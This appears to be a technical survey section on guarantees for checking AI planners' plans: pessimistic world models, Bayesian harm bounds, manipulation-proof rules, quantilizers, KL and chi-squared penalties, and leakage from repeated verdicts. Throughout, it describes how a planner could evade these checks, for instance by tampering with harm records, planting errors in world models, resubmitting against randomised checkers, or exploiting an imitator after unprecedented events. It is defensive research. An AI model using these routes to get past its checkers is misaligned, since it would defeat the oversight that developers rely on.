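Some critics doubt that anyone could model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems could reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a planner carrying out a dangerous plan has to predict the effects of only that plan, while the checker needs a model that does not badly underestimate the risk of any plan.

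### Pessimistic models and their price

Developers who can't make a model accurate for every plan may still be able to make it return a set of possible outcomes that always includes the actual one. If the checker accepts a plan only when every outcome in the set is acceptable, every accepted plan is safe, however inaccurate the model is in other ways.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of over-approximation wherever it is feasible. In their most ambitious proposal for physical systems, the world model is a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics, a simplified description that includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. Nobody can predict people precisely, so the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier can accept the plan only if it is safe under all of them.

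A checker that guards against the worst case rejects some safe plans, and it usually rejects longer ones more often. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 degrees. The model predicts a steady 85 degrees, but its possible error grows by 2 degrees with each step. The worst case is 99 degrees after seven steps and 101 after eight, so the checker rejects the eight-step plan even if the reactor would have stayed at 85.

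A model can also be too pessimistic to be useful. If it allows for a person running into a household robot's path at any moment and at any speed, nobody can prove that the robot can move safely. Developers would then have to exclude some human behaviour from the model, for example by assuming a top speed, and the guarantee would no longer cover a plan that causes somebody to move faster than that.

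### Rejecting an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

A fixed set of possible outcomes stays just as pessimistic however much developers learn. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use evidence to narrow the possibilities. They start with a list of theories, each with a prior weight. Each theory gives probabilities for what developers will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weights into posterior probabilities, raising those of theories that predicted the data well and lowering the others. The checker rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

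Their bound for independent data uses the theory with the largest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability predicted by the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. This bound requires independent observations from the same distribution. The list of theories may be infinite but must be countable, the theories must all differ, and the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory has the highest posterior from some point on, so another theory can then have a larger product only by predicting a higher probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

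With dependent data, the true theory may never have the highest posterior probability, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues show that the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises from one observation to the next. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never drops below δ times the theory's prior.

The checker can use this by ranking the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

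true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory kept

Suppose the true theory had a prior weight of one in a thousand and δ is 1 per cent, so that α must be just under one in 100,000. The developers tolerate a 1 per cent chance of harm, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9.99% | 0.01% |
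| C | 0.01% | 40% |

The checker keeps all three theories and rejects the action because of theory C. If it instead averaged their predictions, weighted by posterior, it would put the risk at 0.006 per cent and allow the action. Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, which is the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. Here that bound is 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

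With this α, the checker might have to keep up to about 69,000 theories when the leading theory has half of the posterior probability, and up to about 1,000 when the leading theory has 99 per cent. Any one of these theories can block an action, so the checker can become less strict as evidence builds up and fewer theories remain.

### Actions chosen after seeing the rule

If a bound held with 99 per cent probability for each action separately, a planner could search thousands of actions for an exception. The bound for dependent data avoids this problem because its δ is the chance that the true theory ever drops out of the set. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the set's highest prediction is at least as high as the true theory's, so the inequality holds for every action at once. Even a planner that knows the rule, the data and all the posteriors then cannot find an exception.

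The bound for independent data also covers every action at once, because the number of observations it needs depends only on when the true theory first ranks above the others. But the bound no longer applies if an adaptive planner's actions produce the observations, because the observations are then not independent draws from one distribution.

With dependent data the planner can adapt, but the theories may include an assumption about the planner. In Bengio and colleagues' main illustration, a theory also describes how the agent chose the actions in the data, so the true theory has to include a correct description of the planner. Developers could avoid this by scoring theories only on how well they predict the results of actions, not the choice of actions. The argument about the posterior still holds, provided that the planner cannot foresee the part of each result that the true theory leaves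 to chance.

The assumption about prior weight is harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using a fair coin and two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If the theories were about harm instead of coin tosses, a checker could be almost sure of a theory that is wrong about the action being checked.

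Even a true theory on the list may have a tiny prior weight. One common convention halves a theory's weight for each extra binary digit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 100 binary digits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so α must be below about 10⁻³² when δ is 1 per cent. At that level, a theory can block an action unless the evidence against it is overwhelming.

Bengio and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much reward is lost through this caution. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion, so the pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. With α close to 0, the checker rejected nearly everything, and both explosions and rewards were rare, while with α close to 1 it rejected little and explosions were frequent. For 99 per cent confidence in this setting, the theorem would require an α of about one in 100,000, which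 is at the cautious end. At large values of α, the checker still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, but it usually underestimated harm for actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, which are the actions a reward-seeking planner would favour.

A planner might also tamper with the evidence. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. Once a planner falsifies a record, the data begin to count against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a small enough α would probably keep both theories in the set until that happens. If tampering is a harm under the true theory, the checker can reject the first attempt to tamper.

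A more immediate problem is that exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute. A neural network would have to estimate them, and a separate search would have to find the most pessimistic theory in the set. If the search misses that theory, an action can only look safer than it otherwise would. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that an agent has not "learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". To keep the guarantee, developers would need a limit on the estimator's error for every action, as they needed one for the world model.

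### Rules that nobody gains by manipulating

Strategic learning has a guarantee of its own that covers every agent. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, write x → y when an agent with features x can pretend to have features y. They leave out manipulation costs because, with only two possible verdicts, the arrows can already take them into account: an arrow exists only where acceptance is worth more than the change costs. A rule is manipulation-proof if it meets this condition for every x and y:

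if x → y and the rule accepts y, then it also accepts x

In their example, a bank customer can hide savings by moving money out before her statement date, but she cannot invent savings. A rule that accepts balances of at least £10,000 is therefore manipulation-proof, while one that accepts only balances below £10,000 is not, because a customer with more can hide the excess.

Applying the condition does not require a population, but it requires a correct list of the arrows from each draft to the plans the planner can turn it into, and so some knowledge of manipulation costs. If the planner can turn any draft into any plan, the only manipulation-proof rules accept everything or reject everything. A manipulation-proof rule is not necessarily safe, since a rule that accepts everything also accepts harmful plans.

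For plan checking, the condition may even be undesirable. Suppose a planner can repair an unsafe draft and submit the safe, repaired plan. A manipulation-proof rule that accepts the repaired plan must also accept the unsafe draft, because otherwise the planner would gain by repairing it. A sound checker can reject the draft and accept the repaired plan.

Zhang and Conitzer show that requiring a manipulation-proof rule can reduce accuracy when manipulation is cosmetic. Suppose half the agents are unqualified and have features A, and the other half are qualified and have features B. An agent at A can imitate B but not C, and an agent at B can imitate C. A rule that accepts only C makes no errors, because only the qualified agents can imitate C. A manipulation-proof rule that accepts B must also accept A, so it misclassifies at least half the agents.

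This loss disappears if imitation is transitive, meaning that an agent who can reach C by way of B can also reach it directly. Every rule then has the same effect as some manipulation-proof rule. In this example, though, the loss disappears because the rule that accepts only C stops working too. A planner that can keep revising a plan with little effort is close to this case.

Zhang and Conitzer's learning theorem again depends on a population, because it limits the share of that population that the learned rule gets wrong. The number of examples it requires depends on the size of the largest group of inputs in which none can reach another, even through a chain of arrows. In the savings example, the largest such group has one input, so learning is easy.

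### Strategic VC dimension

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) allows for agents that want the rule to fail. Each agent has a number r for how much it values acceptance, and a negative r means that it prefers rejection. If unqualified agents want to be accepted and qualified agents want to be rejected, every agent is trying to cause an error. This special case is adversarial classification, in which an attacker may change an input in any way up to a fixed limit.

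The ordinary VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a set of rules can label in every possible way, and the strategic version counts the labels that result after the agents have responded. If it equals v, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

(v + log(1/δ))/ε²

Sundaram and colleagues show that v is at most 2 for separable costs, provided that no agent is indifferent to the verdict. For linear rules with n features, v is at most n + 1 if the cost of a change is measured by a norm or seminorm that is the same wherever the agent starts. If the cost depends on the starting point, v can be infinite, even with two features and agents who all want acceptance. A planner's costs depend on its draft, so this last case probably applies to it.

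Even a small v would not guarantee that the rule works for every plan. The theorem allows for the most damaging change within the budget, but it averages over randomly drawn starting points. With ten features, an ε of 0.001 and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 14 million examples times the constant. Even if some rule could make no errors, the rule learned from those examples might still fail for one starting point in a thousand. This may be acceptable when an attacker has to start from somebody else's photograph, but a planner can choose its starting point. If it can also rewrite the whole plan, its changes are not limited to a small budget.

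### Safeguarded AI in 2026

A guarantee for every plan is easiest to get where the world model is almost exact. Models of software come close, because the definition of a programming language fixes what each instruction should do. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards software. Ammann reports in her revised thesis that it will concentrate first on cybersecurity and has cancelled its planned work on specialised machine learning.

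Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, proposed a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. He also argued that feedback from a trusted proof checker is harder for AI systems to exploit, because they have to prove a program correct in all cases, not only the tested ones.

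Checking plans for the physical world remains a later aim. Ammann describes planning tools, for fields such as energy and transport, that would make recommendations with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Monitors would compare actual events with the model's predictions and report any mismatch. Monitoring could stop a plan that goes wrong gradually, but it would come too late if the plan's first unexpected effect is irreversible.

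Under the thesis, people and AI systems would also write the world models and specifications together. Ammann considers it an open question how much the approach depends on those AI systems being aligned and reliable, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Even with a sound checker, which makes it unnecessary to trust the proof's author, people must still trust whoever wrote the world model. A planner that helped write the model could have put an exploitable error in it before the checker examined any plans.

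## Guarantees that limit how strongly the planner selects

Developers who cannot rule out errors in the world model can limit how strongly the planner selects for them. A checker that is right about nearly all ordinary plans then remains useful, because the limit caps how much more often than usual the planner can submit the plans that the checker gets wrong.

### Why a limit on the density ratio bounds the harm

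Let P(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution, and let π(x) be the probability that the planner submits it. Suppose that no plan is more than r times likelier under the planner than under the base distribution:

π(x) ≤ r · P(x) for every plan x

Let h(x) be the harm that plan x would do, which can be any quantity that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all plans gives

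Σ π(x)h(x) ≤ r · Σ P(x)h(x)

The planner's expected harm is therefore at most r times the base level. This holds even if nobody knows h or the planner's motives, because the limit applies to every plan, however harmful. If one base plan in a billion is catastrophic and r is one million, at most one submitted plan in a thousand is catastrophic.

The same bound makes average-case results about the checker usable. Suppose the world model is badly wrong about one base plan in a million. An unrestricted planner may submit such a plan every time, but with r at 1,000 it can do so at most once in a thousand submissions. Or suppose the checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the catastrophic base plans. If one base plan in a billion is catastrophic, only one in a trillion is both catastrophic and accepted, so with r at one million, the chance that a submitted plan is both is at most one in a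 million.

The guarantee requires that harm never be negative, so developers cannot offset harms with benefits. Suppose 99 per cent of base plans do 1 unit of harm each and the other 1 per cent do 99 units of good. Counting benefits as negative harm, the average harm is zero. A planner that avoids the good plans does 1 unit of harm on average, even though it makes no plan more than about 1.01 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

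### Quantilizers and the best of n plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an agent with this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that follows its instruction to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her agent, the quantilizer, ranks plans by score and then draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Each plan in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen, so r is 1/q.

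*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems. If the base distribution has an expected hidden loss of at most k, a quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution has an expected hidden loss of at most k/q. This bound cannot be tightened without knowing more about the loss, because all of the loss might fall on the plan whose probability the planner raised most. If the planner submits a plan that the base distribution never produces, there is no bound. The quantilizer also achieves the highest expected score for a given limit on the ratio of a plan's probability under the planner to its probability under the base distribution.

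A simpler method is to draw n plans from the base distribution and submit the best. A plan x can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most nP(x), so r is at most n. This uses the many-candidates calculation from "What a population of different agents contributes" as an upper limit. The limit holds however the plan is chosen from the n draws, even if the most harmful one is always chosen.

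Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the flawed score, but only one quantilizer, on one of the control tasks, clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations. In the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A quantilizer that avoids the worst outcomes may therefore do little better than its base distribution.

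### A penalty on KL divergence as a manipulation cost

Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit. When they train a model to earn a reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/P(x))

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the plans that the planner submits. If the penalty has weight β, the planner maximises its average score minus β times this divergence.

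The penalty works as a manipulation cost that developers impose. It depends on how much more likely the planner has made the plan, whereas the cost in strategic classification depends on how far a submission is from its starting point. A planner that always submits a plan with a base probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8β, which rises to 20.7β if the base probability is one in a billion.

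The planner's best response is to make π(x) proportional to

P(x) · e^(score(x)/β)

If the highest and lowest scores differ by G, no density ratio exceeds e^(G/β). The ratio of gain to cost also mattered in the scoring example, but here it is in an exponent. Doubling G/β from 7 to 14 raises the limit on r from about 1,100 to about 1.2 million.

A planner rewarded only for acceptance raises the probability of all accepted plans by the same factor, which is at most 1/a if the checker accepts a share a of base plans. The planner can at most double a plan's probability if the checker accepts half of base plans, but can raise it up to a millionfold if the checker accepts one in a million. A stricter checker therefore makes the planner select more strongly.

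### When the KL penalty fails

If scores have no upper limit, neither does e^(G/β). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a planner can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential.

Their proof raises the probability of scores above some threshold t to c/t. Since those scores are all greater than t, this adds at least about c to the average. When t is large, the KL divergence is roughly

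(c/t) · ln(1/chance of a score above t under the base distribution)

With an exponential tail, the logarithm is about t, so the divergence stays near c however high the threshold is. With a tail that falls as 1/t³, the logarithm is 3 ln t, and the divergence approaches zero as t grows. For example, if c is 10 and t is one million, the average score rises by about 15 while the divergence is about 0.0003.

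Those high scores may be almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true value of plans is light-tailed but the error in the score is heavy-tailed, the score can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than under the base distribution. By the same construction, if the harm that plans can do is heavy-tailed, expected harm can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is tiny. A limit on the density ratio still bounds expected harm, as long as expected harm under the base distribution is finite.

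Loosening the penalty raises true value without limit if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. (The section "Counting errors when one error can be catastrophic" covers how tails affect selection without a penalty.) Kwa and colleagues also sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Using the best text their search found 1 per cent of the time gave a KL divergence of 13.35, because the text was so improbable, and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of true value, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why current training works.

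### The chi-squared limit

The chi-squared divergence is a stricter penalty that uses the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. It is the average of π(x)/P(x) − 1 over the plans the planner submits, so a plan that is a million times more likely under π than under P adds far more to it than to the KL divergence.

The table gives three measures of one selection, the best of a million plans. The last column shows how likely a catastrophe with a base rate of one in a billion could become if developers capped only that measure at the value shown.

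| Measure | Value for the best of a million | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | About 500,000 | 2.2% |
| KL divergence | 12.8 | 65% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for the chi-squared divergence that concerns average performance. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward, which developers can measure, and the true reward, which they can't. If both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, then

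true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

When ρ is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the amount subtracted is about 0.44. A proxy gain of 0.8 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4, but a proxy gain of 0.4 does not guarantee any improvement.

The theorem requires the correlation to be positive under the base policy, and the planner must do only things that the base policy might do. Developers also have to know the correlation, which is difficult when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it omits a harm of a billion units that occurs once in a billion plans. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the true correlation is only about 0.00003. A sample of a million plans would almost certainly contain no catastrophe, so the measured correlation would be perfect.

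The divergence must also cover both the situations that a policy reaches and the actions it takes in each. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's at any one moment eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Small changes to the probability of each step can also multiply. If a planner may double the probability of each step, a plan with 30 steps can become about a billion times more likely.

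In that simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a limit lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The weight for each penalty was chosen to give the best true reward, so developers who cannot measure it might do worse.

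### How much a planner can learn from k verdicts

A planner can also select by submitting a plan, reading the verdict and revising. Suppose developers test every plan on the same hidden random sample of simulated conditions. Any dangerous plan written before they drew the sample passes with probability at most δ. But a planner that sees verdicts can adapt its next plan to the sample, so the bound doesn't directly apply to that plan.

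But if the planner is deterministic, what it does after k verdicts depends on the sample only through those verdicts. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of k accept-or-reject answers, and so at most 2ᵏ plans that it could submit next. Somebody who knew how the planner worked could list them all before drawing the sample. The chance that any dangerous plan on the list would pass is at most

2ᵏ · δ

Choosing at random doesn't help the planner, because the bound holds for each way its random choices could turn out.

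If δ is one in a billion, the bound is about one in a million after 10 verdicts and one in a thousand after 20. After 30 it exceeds 1 and gives no information. Developers can compensate by running more simulations. If every dangerous plan fails in at least 1 per cent of conditions, about 69 more simulations halve δ, which is enough to offset one more verdict.

Revealing a score with 1,000 possible values also gives the planner about as much information as ten verdicts, so developers should keep scores private. If the first acceptance ends the task, the planner can continue only after a rejection, so it has at most k possible plans to submit in k attempts, and the bound falls to kδ. Because the planner then can't use accepted plans as experiments, developers can allow far more attempts.

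Statisticians have a similar problem when an analyst keeps checking new hypotheses against the same held-out data. Their "reusable holdout" compares each result on the analyst's own data with the result on the held-out data. It reveals the held-out result, with random noise added, only when the two disagree. For estimates of averages, the amount of data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of estimates instead of in proportion to it. But these methods protect the accuracy of averages, so developers could not use them to certify that a single plan is safe.

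All these results limit only what the planner learns from verdicts. A planner that already has a copy of the world model can search it privately for errors and exploit one in the first plan it submits.

### Randomised checkers and resubmission

Suppose a checker runs one of several tests at random, and an unsafe plan has a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the planner can resubmit the plan after each rejection and the checker draws a new test each time, the plan has a 63 per cent chance of passing within 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 459.

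Keeping the same random draw for the whole task doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the earlier planner with two exploits faces a checker that picks one of two simulations at random. If the checker keeps its choice, a rejected planner switches to its other exploit and passes on the second attempt. If the checker chooses again for each attempt, the planner has a 97 per cent chance of passing within five attempts. Randomisation stays fully effective only if a rejection ends the task, which permanently rules out some safe plans.

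Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a randomised learner that chooses among n candidate rules over T rounds, where each agent responds only once. The learner's expected regret is at most of order √(T log n), which matches the best possible rate when no agent manipulates.

The result depends on conditions that do not suit plan checking. The learner has to know which inputs each agent can imitate. Before the agent responds, the learner also shows it the rule that was drawn, because hiding the draw can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The learner sees the correct label at the end of each round. In a share of rounds equal to √(log n / T), where n is the number of candidate rules, it accepts everything, so agents have no reason to disguise themselves. With 1,000 candidate rules and a million rounds, that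 is about 2,600 rounds without any check. Hutton and colleagues describe an alternative that never uses the accept-everything rule, but it has higher regret and still learns by making mistakes.

### Whether the base distribution is safe

Every density-ratio bound is a multiple of the harm under the base distribution, so it is worthless if that distribution is dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Nobody has to know which apple is rotten as long as most of the heap is sound. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anybody would estimate its error.

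Developers can study a base distribution by ordinary testing, since nobody has selected its plans to pass the checker. But by the rule of three, they would need about three billion tests without a failure to support a base rate no higher than one in a billion. With three million such tests, the planner could choose from at most 1,000 candidates if the risk must stay below one in a thousand.

One candidate for the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people who would never write a catastrophic plan. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why a planner can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time. The imitator is still a good approximation of the people by the usual measure. A planner that copies the imitator exactly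 has a KL divergence of zero from it, but takes the action 1 per cent of the time.

The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator has no evidence about what the people would do after an unprecedented event, so it gives some weight to every simple possibility. One of these is that they would start maximising the planner's reward. If describing this change takes L extra bits of code, the imitator gives it a weight of at least about 2 to the power −L. A planner can wait for such an event and then adopt that behaviour, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about L bits, even if the people would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

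A limit on the density ratio over the planner's whole lifetime would prevent this only if r were well below 2 to the power L. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty, the tuned model exploited the fact that the base model rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they analyse an ideal version, and nobody has a practical one yet.

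### Rare useful plans and repeated selection

A safe base distribution may contain few useful plans. If a share g of base plans is useful, developers need about 3/g candidates for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With a base catastrophe rate of p, the bound on risk is then 3p/g. If p is one in a billion and g is one in a million, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If useful plans are as rare as catastrophic ones, the bound is 3, which places no limit on the risk because a probability cannot exceed 1.

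Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reach a similar conclusion for agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. They find that quantilizing can help when states with high true reward greatly outnumber states with a corrupted reward. If ten of the plans that look excellent are exploits, a random choice among those plans picks an exploit 1 per cent of the time when 1,000 plans look excellent, but 83 per cent of the time when only twelve do. The tasks for which developers most want a capable planner may be like the second case, because ordinary plans do not solve them.

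The risk also builds up over many tasks. If the base rate is one in a billion, developers would have to limit r to 100 to keep the total risk below one in a thousand over 10,000 plans.

Selection can also accumulate in the base distribution. If developers train each new base model on the best plan out of every thousand from the previous one, three rounds could make some plans a billion times more likely than at the start. We could then infer almost nothing about the current model from the original base rate.

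### Who enforces the limit

A quantilizer enforces its own limit on how strongly it selects, which is a weakness if the planner can change itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. A KL penalty also enforces the limit weakly, because it applies only in situations that arise in training, and a planner might select more strongly afterwards.

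Developers can instead apply the limit to the planner's output. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but has not been tested. The method uses data from the safe policy to look for the loosest limit on the density ratio that keeps the expected loss within the user's tolerance. It then draws actions and randomly discards some so that the rest respect the limit. The guarantee holds for finite samples and without a correct model of the loss, but it requires the loss to be bounded and the world to respond to actions as it did before. A safe policy's data will also rarely include a one-in-a-billion harm.

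To apply such a limit, developers must calculate how likely the planner was to produce each plan. This is difficult for a planner that reasons at length before it writes. The final plan may be nearly certain given the reasoning that the planner did, but the density ratio depends on the plan's probability averaged over all the reasoning that the planner might have done.

Developers can use the best-of-n bound to avoid this calculation if they have a separate, fixed model generate the n candidates and let the capable planner only choose among them. The density ratio is then at most n, even if the planner is trying to cause harm. Here n includes candidates that the checker rejects and any generated to replace them. The planner cannot contribute a plan of its own under this arrangement, however good the plan is. It must also have no influence on the generator's instructions or training, because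 if it could write the instructions, it could ask for the plan it wants.
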